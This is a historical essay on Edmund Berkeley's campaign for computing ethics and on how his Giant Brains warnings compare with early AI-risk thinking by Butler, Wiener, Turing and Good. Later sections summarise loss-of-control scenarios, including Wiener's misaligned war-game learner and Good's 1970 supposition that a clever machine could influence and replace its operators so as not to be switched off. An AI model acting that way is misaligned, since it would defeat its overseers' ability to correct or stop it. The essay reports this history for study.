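# Edmund Berkeley's legacy as a forerunner of computing ethics and AI risk concern

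## Berkeley's career and his campaign inside the computing profession

Edmund Callis Berkeley (1909–1988) was an American actuary who helped found the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computing, and wrote *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949), the first popular book on computers. From 1958 onwards he campaigned to make computer specialists answer for how others used their work. The campaign and the book are the basis for two claims about his legacy, that he was a forerunner of computing ethics and that he gave an early warning about thinking machines. The claims concern different dangers. One is misuse, in which people do harm with a machine that works as they intend. The other is loss of control, in which harm comes from a machine that acts against the intentions of its makers or users, or that they can no longer stop. Berkeley campaigned mostly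 against misuse, but loss of control appears at a few points in the record, which matter for the claim about thinking machines.

### From insurance to computers

Berkeley graduated in mathematics from Harvard in 1930 and gave a commencement address on "Modern Methods of Thinking". He wanted to be a creative mathematician, but it was the first year of the Depression and his parents wanted him to earn a salary, so he became an actuarial clerk. In *On the Procrustean Bed*, his biographer Bernadette Longo (2013) quotes his later complaint about "the Circe of being practical". In 1934 he moved to the Prudential insurance company, where he came to computing through punched-card machines, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Edmund C. Berkeley*. During the war the Navy posted him to Howard Aiken's Computation Laboratory at Harvard, where he worked on the Mark II, a calculator built from relay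 switches. Grace Hopper, later one of the best-known figures in American computing, also worked there.

Back at Prudential, Berkeley studied how the company could use electronic machines, which led to its purchase of a Univac I. In 1947 he invited seven friends to the meeting from which the ACM grew, and he served as its secretary until 1953. He left Prudential in 1948. By his own account, one reason was that a change of vice-presidents had cut back the work he enjoyed. A second was that he had concluded nuclear war was the greatest hazard facing the world, and the company had forbidden him to work against it even in his own time.

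From then on he lived by consulting, writing and publishing. *Giant Brains*, which includes a discussion of how society might control thinking machines, came out the next year. In 1951 he started Computers and Automation, the magazine that became his platform. He also sold small robots and construction kits. An advertisement in Computers and Automation (1959) offers the Brainiac kit for $17.95. It came with over 600 parts, a flashlight battery, and instructions for some 150 small machines, including one that proved syllogisms and one that played tic-tac-toe.

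Berkeley meant the kits to teach symbolic logic, which treats reasoning as a kind of algebra. A switch can stand for a statement, closed for true and open for false. Two switches in a row light a bulb only when both are closed, which represents "and"; two side by side light it when either is closed, which represents "or". Someone who wired a Brainiac was building an argument and testing it by hand. Longo writes that Berkeley believed people who learned to reason this way would apply the habit to social questions and use it for the benefit of humanity. His view of the Cold War connected this belief to peace. In a 1955 entry for his Harvard class report, he called the century's conflict "a struggle of ideas" that neither side could win with bombs or any other hardware, which would make better reasoning a way out of war.

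He added in the same entry that he no longer spoke as freely because of Senator Joseph McCarthy. Longo blames the politics of the period for much of Berkeley's later obscurity. But Berkeley's theory also had a problem, because the people who understood logic machines best were designing guidance systems for missiles, and their training in logic had not led them to his conclusions.

### A letter and a ballot

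Berkeley dated the start of the debate to the end of 1957. In two chapters of his 1962 book *The Computer Revolution*, reprinted in his renamed magazine, Computers and People (1976), he recalled that people in the field had until then taken the benefits of computers for granted. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and a Mrs P. Cammer of Huntington, Long Island, turned down a subscription offer, writing that computers were, on the whole, "more of a curse to humanity than they are a blessing". Berkeley printed her letter and in February 1958 followed it with an editorial called "Cooperation in Horror".

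In April Berkeley wrote to some 18,000 computer people and asked whether the magazine should discuss the social responsibility of computer scientists or keep to technical subjects. Two weeks later he had 217 votes: 118 for discussion, 83 against, and 16 with some other view (Computers and Automation, 1958). By September the count was about 250 to 140. One reader had telephoned to say that his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would cancel its subscription. We can infer little about the profession's views from this majority, since the first count represents roughly one in eighty of those who received the letter, and people who cared about the subject had more reason to reply.

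The same caution applies to a survey that September, in which Berkeley asked the editors of 92 trade and technical magazines about their policy on printing discussion of scientists' social responsibility. Longo reports that Berkeley found 60 per cent of respondents would print it at least sometimes. Berkeley's news release was titled "Editorial Policy of 50 Technical Magazines", which suggests that about 50 editors answered. If so, the 60 per cent represents about thirty magazines, or about a third of those he approached.

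### The locksmith

Berkeley answered his critics under his pen name, Neil Macdonald, in an article with "logic and common sense" in its title. The article fills most of pages 22 to 29 of the May 1958 issue. The magazine's pages carry that date, and Berkeley repeated it the following year. Longo gives May in her text but January in a footnote, and LeadDev's *The parable of the locksmith* (2020), an adaptation for software developers, also gives January.

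Berkeley answered three objections. One reader thought the subject deserved an occasional article at most. Berkeley replied that a subject should get space in proportion to the urgency of its problems, and pointed to the recession. More than five million Americans were out of work, and computer scientists could be calculating remedies, as they already did for businesses with falling sales. A second reader considered computer people unqualified in social science. Berkeley replied that a mathematician can usually start doing good work on a new problem after a few days' study. That is too confident, as his own remarks about how little reliable data the social sciences have suggest. He used a parable to answer the third and most serious objection, from Herbert Keller of New York, who held that computer scientists have no responsibilities beyond those of all scientists and citizens.

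A stranger asks a locksmith to make a key for a safe but refuses to say whose safe it is. He offers good pay, all the tools the locksmith could want, interesting scientific problems, and permission to publish some papers if they don't reveal too much, a condition that readers doing classified research would probably have recognized. The locksmith must work blindfolded. He has doubts, but a living is hard to earn and the stranger "would just get another locksmith", so he goes. After several years he opens the safe, and the stranger pays him and warns him to keep quiet. A few weeks later the locksmith reads in the newspaper that the safe held an extremely intelligent mechanism for directing flying weapons, some as small as a wasp. Its owner can use it to find and kill any person or destroy any city, and the stranger has announced that the world will now obey him.

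The mechanism may be intelligent, but it does exactly what its owner wants. The parable is about misuse.

Berkeley first asked whether the story was mere fiction, and answered that it matched too much of recent history. He then asked whether the stranger was a criminal. Relying on *Tyranny on Trial* (1954), an account of the Nuremberg trial by Whitney Harris, one of its prosecutors, he argued that the tribunal had made aggressive war a crime and that nobody could claim absolute immunity for following orders. Finally, he asked whether the locksmith could have known and had done right. He answered that the law already expects a locksmith to satisfy himself that a customer has a right to open a safe, and that the more valuable the contents, the closer he should look.

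Berkeley then applied the locksmith analogy to intercontinental missiles with hydrogen warheads. The locksmiths were the people who made the warheads, those who made the rocket motors, and the computer scientists who made the guidance. He argued that they had to judge the customer by his actions, since he might lie or might not understand his own motives. For each of two countries in an arms race, Berkeley proposed asking whether it surrounded the other with bases, whether its forces and nuclear tests were growing, whether it made territorial claims that it could probably win only by force, and whether its economy could do without war preparations. He concluded that the computer scientist had a duty to answer such questions "because without him the safe cannot be opened".

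The argument's weak point is the step from the second stage to the tests. The Nuremberg tribunal had condemned particular leaders for wars they had started. It had not shown that a government buying missiles in 1958 was planning a war, and under the tests, which apply to both sides, both or neither might well be guilty.

The article does not separately rebut the locksmith's excuse that someone else would replace him, but a rebuttal can be assembled from two of its points. The first is the duty to examine the customer, which still applies when a less careful locksmith works nearby. The second is Berkeley's remark about the safe, which is true of computer scientists as a group but not of any one of them. If one refuses and a colleague takes the job, the missile still gets its guidance system. As an argument about consequences, the remark works only if many people refuse together, which may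 be why the article ends by calling for a committee of computer scientists to think the matter out.

Before that call, Berkeley addressed the excuse that each step into weapons work is a small one. In his example, one engineer works only on early-warning radar, another designs a missile to shoot down missiles, and a third works on guidance for an intercontinental missile that his country will fire only in reply. A fourth calculates the spread of poison gas, also for use only in reply. Each can point to someone whose work is hardly different. Berkeley called this fallacy by its textbook name, "the argument of the beard," because nobody can say how many whiskers make a beard, yet bearded men exist. The warning system then mistakes a meteor for a missile, or a badly maintained computer fails, and at least 20 million people die.

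The danger in the example has now become loss of control, because a faulty system starts a war that nobody intends, though the machine has no purposes of its own. A real case soon followed on 5 October 1960, when the radar station at Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon and its computers reported missiles on their way from Russia. The alarm at the American air defence headquarters rose to its highest level, but the officer in command doubted it. The echoes turned out to be taking 75 seconds to return, whereas a missile's would take an eighth of a second. Berkeley told the story alongside the parable in his 1962 book and included the moon in his imagined war.

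The parable also appeared elsewhere, though not always in a form Berkeley liked. In December 1958 the *Journal of Machine Accounting* reprinted about fifteen of the article's seventy-odd paragraphs. Its editor, Charles Johnson, added comments calling it "presumptuous" to suppose that computer scientists could regulate the behaviour of the world. Berkeley, writing as "Macdonald", protested that he had supposed no such thing and demanded space for the whole article. Johnson refused, but corrected the spelling of Macdonald's name. Berkeley then appealed, still as Macdonald, to the editor of *Computers and Automation*, a post he held himself, and printed everything, including Johnson's letter.

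### The ACM committee

On 2 June 1958 Berkeley wrote to the ACM's secretary to ask for a committee on two questions. The first was whether computer scientists have a special responsibility to advance socially desirable applications and help prevent undesirable ones, as atomic scientists had accepted for their own field. The second was whether, regardless of the answer to the first, the committee could recommend new applications of social value, such as help in reducing unemployment. The ACM's Council agreed within days that the president could appoint the committee. Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania chaired it, and the other members were Arvid Jacobson of Wayne State University, Melvin Shader of IBM and Berkeley himself.

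Longo uses the members' letters and Berkeley's meeting notes to reconstruct the argument that followed, making it the best-documented part of the campaign. Gorn first pointed out that many ACM members did government work, so discussing undesirable applications would raise questions of patriotism. He believed that the ACM "has a purely scientific function" and should explore what computers can do, whether others then used the results for good or ill.

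Berkeley answered by defining desirable applications as those that saved effort in useful work, advanced knowledge or increased happiness, and did not lead to widespread death, unemployment, disease or loss of democratic freedoms. He added that the ACM had members in several countries and had obligations to all of them. He also reminded the committee that missiles would not work without computer scientists.

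Jacobson rejected that appeal to internationalism. He wanted the ACM to discuss applications, through persuasion and education, but he regarded the computer as a social good in itself because it served nearly every field of research. He argued that loyalty to one's own country came before loyalty to the United Nations, and that in a world of national rivalries the ACM was an American body. He asked his colleagues to leave the subject out of any resolution.

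At the meeting on 1 October, someone raised a version of the locksmith's excuse, that people would make weapons with or without computers. According to his notes, Berkeley replied that a question people could settle without a computer was trivial, and that a better example was "What sort of information shall you read?" He imagined a machine that held a pattern of a person's needs and interests and selected reading to fit it. Nobody had built such a machine, he noted, but it would be "filled with social consequences".

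The notes from 1958 come close to describing what engineers now call a recommender system. In the passages Longo quotes, Berkeley identified a question but did not say what the consequences would be or who would suffer them. The committee's report does not pursue the question or mention the machine.

Computers and Automation (1961) reprints the report in full. The report's reasoning starts from the division of labour: as people come to depend on one another's specialised work, each specialist's responsibilities grow with his power to affect others, so a scientist in an influential position has different duties from a fur trapper. The report then gives four findings about the computer specialist.

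- He cannot rightly ignore his responsibilities.
- He cannot rightly delegate them. If he finds an employer's orders immoral, he must argue or resign, or both.
- He cannot rightly neglect to think about how his special role may benefit or harm society. It would be wrong, for example, to share in using computers to exterminate millions of people.
- He cannot rightly avoid choosing when responsibilities conflict, as when "the advancement of pure knowledge" collides with "science in the service of humanity".

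The last finding shows how the four men could all sign the report, which treats Gorn's ideal of pure knowledge as a legitimate value and does not rank it below Berkeley's. The report requires only that the specialist not avoid the decision.

The committee listed research on cancer and mental illness, the solution of traffic problems, and machine translation as desirable applications. It illustrated an undesirable one with a quotation from William Pickering, head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who foresaw that a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer would make the decision to destroy an enemy nation, and that a human observer who wanted to check the calculations would already be too late. The quotation concerns the decision to launch, so it is narrower than the judgement against missile guidance systems that Longo reads in it. The harm comes from a process that people can no longer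 stop, which makes the one undesirable application that the report describes in detail a case of loss of control. Berkeley did not originate the warning, but he had published it in March 1958 and helped to put it before the ACM.

The committee's recommendations were modest. It asked the Council to approve publishing the report without binding the ACM, encourage discussion in print, allow forums at ACM meetings, and keep the committee "on a stand-by basis". The committee had agreed from the start that recommending an official position was not part of its job.

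Even so, when the Council informally received the report on 4 December 1958, it tabled it. Gorn explained that members had not had time to study it. Berkeley complained that the report was "bottled up". It came out in January, and the Council formally accepted it on 4 March 1959. The May issue of Computers and Automation adds that a motion to discharge the committee failed. It also mentions an earlier letter from Professor Wilkes, a Council member in Cambridge, England, who worried that if ACM publications carried such material, foreign authorities might treat them differently, for instance in their postal classification.

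The committee had itself requested "stand-by" status. By May 1961 it had organised only two sessions at annual meetings and had not written a second report. Berkeley acknowledged in print that people who worked on military computers had meanwhile begun to question its first report. They saw their work as deterrence and as patriotic.

### The anniversary dinner

In August 1972 the ACM marked its twenty-fifth anniversary with a dinner at the Sheraton Hotel in Boston and honoured Berkeley as a founder. The organisers gave him the topic "Horizons", though some members had urged them to keep him off the programme.

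In a speech of less than seven minutes, Berkeley accused the ACM of "gross neglect of responsibility" for failing to investigate whether computer applications were good or evil. He said the use of computers in Vietnam made him ashamed to belong to the field, and he told those who worked on military applications to quit their jobs. He also said Honeywell practised "atrocity engineering" in designing antipersonnel bombs. Hopper stood up and walked out, and several prominent members followed her. Fourteen years earlier, Honeywell had bought the back page of the issue with the locksmith in it. In the same issue, beside Berkeley's quotations on Nuremberg, a contractor advertised for mathematicians to work on the Air Force's ballistic missiles.

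Berkeley also predicted that mankind would be extinct within 500 years because of nuclear weapons and irreversible changes to the environment, such as rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He expected the vested interests of large corporations to "checkmate" any solution, and proposed an association for the "Prevention of Doomsday". Although Berkeley had written *Giant Brains* and this was the largest professional audience he was likely to get, surviving accounts of the speech do not list thinking machines among the causes.

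The evidence for what happened that evening is weaker than the evidence for the committee. *Computerworld*, a trade newspaper, reported the speech on its front page on 23 August 1972, under a headline that included the charge of neglect. Longo relies on a 2005 article by Eric Weiss, the toastmaster, for the forecast of extinction, the attack on Honeywell and Hopper's part in the walk-out. A second witness, Walter Carlson, a president of the ACM, recalled in Berkeley's 1988 obituary that people left in the middle of the talk, but he did not name them.

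That obituary also corrects the IEEE Computer Society's biography, which Longo credits to Weiss. According to the biography, the ACM's leaders were so embarrassed that the organisation never publicly referred to the speech again, but Carlson's recollection appeared in the ACM's own magazine, *Communications of the ACM*. Weiss is the only source for another detail. In February 2012, almost forty years after the dinner, he told Longo that he had overheard Berkeley remark to his wife that these people held "two opposing ideas" in their heads at once.

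## What Giant Brains said about dangerous machines, compared with other early warnings

Nine years before he asked the ACM for a committee, Berkeley ended *Giant Brains* with a chapter on "social control", his term for the laws, agencies and attitudes a society uses to keep machines safe and share their benefits. The earlier chapters explain how computers work and what people might do with them, but this one, Chapter 12, is mostly about harm. Berkeley wrote that leaving the subject out would be "hardly right or proper", because scientists should care what their discoveries lead to, as the atomic scientists had begun to do. He expected some readers to find the chapter out of place in a scientific book and advised them to skip it.

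### The robot machine

In *Giant Brains*, Berkeley argued that society had to control the combination of a machine that thinks with a machine that acts, which he called the robot machine. He first considered the objection that a machine that only thinks needs no control, because it just takes in and puts out information, which is "just an arrangement of marks" and harmless in itself. He granted that information does good or evil only when a person or another machine acts on it. But he answered that people build computers because they mean to act on the results. A guided missile, for example, carries a mechanical brain only so that it can reach its target.

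Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had connected the two kinds of machine a year earlier. Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, described the fast computer as "an ideal central nervous system" for automatic control, with photoelectric cells or thermometers as senses and motors as limbs. Berkeley listed *Cybernetics* in his bibliography, under the human brain, but did not mention Wiener in the chapter. Berkeley went further and proposed that society regulate the combination. This shaped the rest of his argument, because if the danger of a computer lies in how it is used, society needs to watch the people who use it.

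### Two stories of revolt

Berkeley took his examples of what could go wrong from fiction. He called Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) perhaps the first study of the consequences of a machine that thinks, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) perhaps the next. Frankenstein's creature looks for fair treatment, finds none, and kills his maker's family and friends after Frankenstein stops making a mate for him. In *R.U.R.* a factory sells artificial workers to anyone who can pay, for labour or for war. Its managers make some of the robots able to feel pain. Those robots unite the others, and together they kill every human except one architect.

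Both stories are about loss of control. Berkeley asked "what is fact and what is fancy" in them, and considered the revolt fancy. He doubted that robot machines would be dangerous "by themselves and of their own 'free will'", but thought the danger would become great "as soon as antisocial human beings have access to the controls".

Berkeley's warning is therefore about misuse. He brought up machine takeover in his summary of *R.U.R.* only to set it aside. He did not rule it out, since he wrote "doubtful" and called all the chapter's conclusions provisional, but he never returned to the possibility, and none of his remedies deals with it.

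Berkeley also left out the case where a well-meaning person gives a machine a bad instruction or the machine breaks down, which involves neither free will nor a villain. By 1958 he had noticed part of this gap, as the faulty warning system in the locksmith article shows.

In Giant Brains, long before his forecast at the 1972 dinner, Berkeley was frightened enough by misuse to consider human extinction. He wrote that weapons in the wrong hands could now kill most of the people on earth in a day or two, and that scientists had already used mechanical brains on problems about atomic explosives and guided missiles. He thought people couldn't return to a simpler life, because nobody could stop the spread of technical knowledge, or escape by moving away, because an aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour could reach any place on earth within 48 hours. He also warned against relying on luck, citing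 the dinosaurs and the blight that had destroyed America's chestnut trees despite scientists' best efforts, and wrote that insects and fungi seemed fitter to survive than men.

### Unemployment

The other main harm Berkeley warned of was to people's livelihoods. He expected automatic production combined with automatic control to cut the labour needed in a great many factories, mines and farms. In an extreme case, a factory would need only one watchman, like a hydroelectric plant. He thought this differed from earlier technological unemployment only in amount. Employees would have to ask what to do when a machine made years of skill worthless, and businessmen would have to ask who would buy their goods if half their customers had lost their jobs.

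The harm in Berkeley's second example can happen without an antisocial person controlling the machines, so his explanation of where the danger comes from does not quite cover it. But the machines still do what their owners want, so the harm is closer to misuse than to loss of control.

Wiener shared Berkeley's fear. The *New York Times* commissioned an essay from him in 1949. In an extract printed by Gizmodo, he predicted "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories adopted the new machines without changing how they valued people. The newspaper never ran the essay. It stayed in MIT's archives until an independent scholar found it in December 2012, according to dusan's note *Norbert Wiener* (2013) on the website Monoskop.

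About three years after *Cybernetics*, *Time* magazine reported on a dinner in Manhattan where Wiener repeated the warning to managers. Another speaker, Luther Gulick of the Institute of Public Administration, estimated that intelligent machines would replace about 7.5 million workers in ten years. A vice-president of Remington Rand, which made the Univac, assured the guests that his company had not created a Frankenstein's monster.

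### Control "if men were reasonable"

Berkeley first described the controls that reasonable people would adopt, and postponed the question of whether people are reasonable. He favoured private ownership under public regulation for a great many robot machines, as Americans already had for railroads, banks and life insurance. Guided missiles and automatic gunfire control had reached "the stage of acute public concern", and he wanted the Department of Defense to keep them under close control. His precedent was Congress's decision in 1946 to place atomic energy under a public commission.

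Berkeley proposed that an international agency, such as an organ of the United Nations, inspect and control any robot machine activity that closely affected public safety. The agency would answer to a body representing all the people in the world. Missiles and robot pilots take so much manufacturing skill that the agency could work out which factories were able to make them. Because a computer, or "giant brain", helps to solve scientific problems about weapons of mass destruction, Berkeley wrote, the agency "would need to inspect the problems being solved on such machines".

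Berkeley's most original proposal in the chapter was to have inspectors examine the calculations computers were running, because the hardware does not reveal whether a machine is working on an insurance table or a bomb. Only a few large machines existed, so inspectors could have visited every one. He did not explain how they would recognise a weapons problem when the same equations are also used in civilian physics, or what would happen if a government turned them away. His military proposals also conflict, since inspection would have required the Department of Defense to open its most secret work to foreigners. In 1949 he was ready to trust that department with the missiles, but by 1958 he was telling computer scientists to examine the motives of any government that ordered them.

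To address unemployment, Berkeley proposed a rule to divide the net profits from robot machinery between the people most involved in devising it and society as a whole. The rule would allow for rewards to inventors, incentives to keep inventing, help for workers who lost their jobs, lower prices and money for research. He gave no percentages, but thought the rule could be less complicated than some existing tax rules.

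To show that a vast increase in production was possible, he compared the United States in 1939 and 1943. Employment rose from 45 million to 52.5 million people, while the index of industrial production rose from 109 to 239. By these figures, production per person employed rose 88 per cent in four years.

The figures show that industrial output can more than double in a short time, but the increase came from a war economy that filled idle factories and lengthened working hours, so they can't show that robot machines would have the same effect. Dividing output by employment also overstates the gain per worker, because the index covers only industry while the employment figure appears to cover everyone with a job. A farmhand who moved to an aircraft plant raised the index without changing the number employed. Berkeley's main problem was how to share abundance when machines put people out of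 work, but in his example employment rose and much of the extra output was weapons.

### Why men were not reasonable

Berkeley admitted that his scheme seemed "glaringly impractical" because most people are unreasonable most of the time. Of the three obstacles he named, ignorance worried him least, since the public wanted information about science and magazines were supplying it.

Berkeley considered prejudice far more serious, because a prejudiced person does not believe the information. He described it as an infectious disease that starts when someone goes without affection, food or opportunity, cannot express his resentment reasonably, and finds other people to hurt instead. The cure was to befriend the patient, win his trust and let him talk out his hatreds. This treats one person at a time, and Berkeley did not say how to apply it to a nation. His main example was that one of the most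 scientific countries in the world had become one of the most prejudiced between 1933 and 1939, which is hard to reconcile with his later hope that practice in logic would improve people's social judgement.

Berkeley's idea of a narrow point of view was loyalty that grows from self to family to community but stops at the nation, even though the new machines are a problem for every country. He considered scientists an honourable exception, but Jacobson's patriotism on the ACM committee nine years later suggests otherwise.

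Berkeley knew of no existing group with both the strength and the vision to solve the problem. He therefore asked individuals to take on "an added load of social responsibility", as people do in wartime. The same idea was behind his 1958 campaign. He also asked for a public body to study, educate, advise and exercise "some measure of control". It would combine an Atomic Energy Commission, a Bacterial Defense Commission, a Mental Health Commission and a Robot Machine Commission. Mental health fits the list because he had just diagnosed prejudice as a disease. He did not say who would appoint the commission or what it could forbid.

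### Four other warnings

Berkeley's history of the subject leaves out the English writer Samuel Butler, who published the letter "Darwin Among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. In the letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his early writings, Butler predicted that machines would succeed mankind as rulers of the earth. The British mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good considered what would follow if machines could design better machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is his best-known treatment of the question, though he had published the central idea by 1959.

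| Writer | Where the danger comes from | Does the machine escape its makers' intentions? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 1949 | Antisocial people at the controls; loss of jobs | No | Regulation, inspection, a public commission, broader loyalties |
| Butler, 1863 | People who keep improving machines | Yes, gradually and without a revolt | Destroy every machine |
| Wiener, 1948–1960 | Rulers who use machines against others; badly chosen purposes; speed | Yes, most clearly in 1960 | Make sure of the purpose before starting the machine |
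| Turing, 1951 | Machines that think better than people | Yes | None, though he mentions switching off the power |
| Good, 1959–1970 | Machines that design better machines | It depends on their aims | Give them the aim of serving people; found an association to study the problem |

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, with entries for Butler, Čapek, Turing and Good. It has no entry for Berkeley, as one would expect if his warning was about misuse. But it has no entry for Wiener either, so a missing entry is weak evidence that someone was unimportant.

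### The wrong purpose

Wiener came closest to Berkeley's view and almost agreed with him on one point. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener discussed a governing machine, imagined by the Dominican friar Père Dubarle, that would gather data on markets and opinion and calculate the state's best policy. In the 1954 edition, he wrote that he feared a person or group would use the machine to control everyone else, not that the machine would gain "autonomous control over humanity". He was more suspicious of governing by calculation than Berkeley, who had looked forward in *Giant Brains* to settling economic questions "by calculation instead of by arguments and counting noses".

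In the same chapter, Wiener also described a danger that does not depend on a tyrant. He recalled the story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He argued that a decision-making machine that cannot learn would be just as literal-minded, while one that can learn resembles the genie in the bottle and "will in no way be obliged" to decide as its owners would have. He had recognized the problem of literal-mindedness by 1949. In the unpublished essay, as quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he predicted that machines would do what we ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do".

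In the *Giant Brains* chapter on future uses, Berkeley described a machine that would take in information about a factory's orders, materials, equipment and workers and produce the best possible schedule. He asked what "best" meant, and answered that people would decide and set the machine accordingly, just as they decide what is "warm" and set a thermostat.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Working as its owner had set it, the factory could bankrupt him by filling his stores with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Berkeley had treated choosing the setting as a matter of turning a dial, but Wiener considered it the hard part.

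The bottle example is weak because any owner would notice the bottles piling up, but Wiener's larger argument depends on speed. People correct a machine by watching what it does and reacting, so if it acts faster than they can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. His worse case was a learning machine that controls the button in a nuclear war. It could not practice in real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's interests, "even that of national survival".

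Wiener's evidence that machines could surprise their makers came from checkers. A simple program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and uses those weights in later play. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it, and he counted this as an escape from "completely effective control". The loss of control was only partial, since the machine still played checkers and its programmer could still switch it off.

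Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a program of this kind, rejected Wiener's warning. Freethink quotes his reply that a machine "does not possess a will" and that only what people put into it comes out. Berkeley had relied on much the same premise in 1949 when he doubted that robot machines would act from free will. The premise may be right, but it does not answer Wiener, because the factory owner in his example goes bankrupt when the machine does exactly what it was programmed to do.

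### Machines that outgrow their makers

Butler described machines as evolving, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. Each improvement serves somebody's interest, so people keep making machines better at regulating themselves, and more and more workers spend their lives tending them. In the end man becomes to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would depend on people for repairs and reproduction. He still called for "war to the death" and a return to the primeval condition of the race, an escape that Berkeley considered impossible. Butler had anticipated that objection, arguing that if people could no longer destroy their machines, their servitude had already begun. His tone is so playful that it is hard to know how much of this he meant.

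Turing described a rapid evolution instead of a slow one. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning by Turing from 1951, in which he supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that humans as a species would still feel greatly humbled.

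Good explained why the change might be so fast. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, including Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The abstract of Good's 1965 article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In 1959, however, as Muehlhauser records, he had written that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

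The robot machines in chapter 12 of *Giant Brains* are stronger and faster than people, but they do not learn from experience or design their successors. Berkeley had come across work that pointed toward such machines, since his references for the robot machine include Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on programming a computer to play chess.

Berkeley went further than the other four in proposing government measures. He sketched, if only roughly, inspectors, a regulator, a division of profits and a commission. Wiener advised people to be sure that the purpose in the machine was the one they really desired, but he named no office that would check. Berkeley's inspectors might have caught some mistakes of that kind as they read through the problems on a giant brain, though he intended them to look for weapons.

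In a 1970 passage quoted by Muehlhauser, Good argued that switching off the power was not a simple solution, because a clever enough machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He now proposed an association to consider the implications, and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Berkeley had asked for his Robot Machine Commission twenty-one years earlier, to deal with the people who controlled the machines.

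## How Longo and other historians judge him

Most historians who have written about Berkeley focus on the insurance man who helped found the ACM or the author who explained computers to the public. Longo is the historian who put his campaign for social responsibility at the centre of her account of his life, so any claim about his legacy in ethics depends heavily on her work.

### Longo's thesis

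According to its publisher's summary, Longo's biography *Edmund Berkeley and the Social Responsibility of Computer Professionals* (2015) argues that Berkeley's "populist notions of computer development in the public interest did not prevail", but that his life shows the human side of a continuing dispute about what computer professionals owe to society. His notions were populist because he sold small machines to ordinary Americans when even universities and government agencies could barely afford a computer.

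Ordinary people now own computers, as Berkeley envisioned, but his hope that practice with logical machines would make them more peaceful did not come true.

Longo explains in her preface that she began by asking how the words people use for computers affect the relationships they think possible with them. She was studying the metaphors "robot" and "brain" when a colleague pointed her to *Giant Brains*. The research took 15 years. She worked through Berkeley's papers at the Charles Babbage Institute in Minnesota and the records of his schools, and obtained his FBI file under the Freedom of Information Act, a step she describes as pivotal.

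Longo made her boldest claim in a draft of the introduction and first chapter that she presented at a workshop in 2013. She writes that Berkeley "was largely written out" of computer history, while Doug Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, became a hero of it. Both men believed that people and machines working together could save the world, and Engelbart may have seemed "kooky" too. She attributes the difference to each man's political circumstances.

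Longo's explanation starts from secrecy. Scientists had a tradition of sharing results across borders, but after the atomic bomb the American government came to see scientific knowledge, and the people who held it, as a danger. She borrows Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's idea that secrecy is a form of regulation, because officials who control information also control what the public can discuss. She also uses the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that a dominant group of insiders decides what counts as acceptable knowledge. Her main example is Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the building of the bomb and lost his security clearance after hearings in 1954. His downfall was public, but Longo writes that many more people, including Berkeley, went through hearings in closed rooms.

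### The insurance man and the teacher

The historian Atsushi Akera gives a much less political account. In *Edmund Berkeley and the Origins of ACM* (Communications of the ACM, 2007), he describes Berkeley as a "methods expert", someone who studied how clerks worked and how to save their time. After the war, Prudential let Berkeley investigate what current science could offer the company. He calculated that an electronic machine, which nobody had yet built, could process Prudential's 11.22 million monthly billing records with 230,000 fewer hours of labour a year, and that the company would save a quarter of a million dollars, not counting the cost of the machine.

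At 2,000 hours a year per clerk, that is the work of about 115 people. Berkeley had already calculated how much clerical work machines could replace at one employer when he warned in *Giant Brains* that automatic machines would take people's jobs.

Akera traces the ACM to the same work. To keep up with the new machines, Berkeley first tried a committee of insurance companies, which proved too narrow. In June 1947 he circulated a notice proposing a society for mathematicians, engineers, manufacturers, officials and anyone else with an interest. He quoted an appeal for the free exchange of information by Samuel Caldwell of MIT, who was frustrated by the secrecy around military computer projects. By August, 175 people from 64 organisations had written to express interest. This gives Longo's account some independent support, because Berkeley was already objecting to secrecy when he helped found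 the ACM, a decade before his campaign.

For Berkeley's years at Prudential, Akera refers readers to a 1997 article by JoAnne Yates, who studied the dealings between life insurers and the early computer industry. Longo, in *Edmund Berkeley, computers, and modern methods of thinking* (2004), examined how Berkeley applied symbolic logic to relay computer design and called him an influential force in early computer science. Sugimoto, in *Edmund C. Berkeley as a Popularizer and an Educator of Computers* (2013), adds that Claude Shannon, whose 1938 paper showed how to analyse switching circuits with algebra, fine-tuned the design of Berkeley's kits.

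Longo described Berkeley as largely written out of history, but in the same year Sugimoto wrote that historians had "widely discussed" his contributions to the ACM.

### Was he written out?

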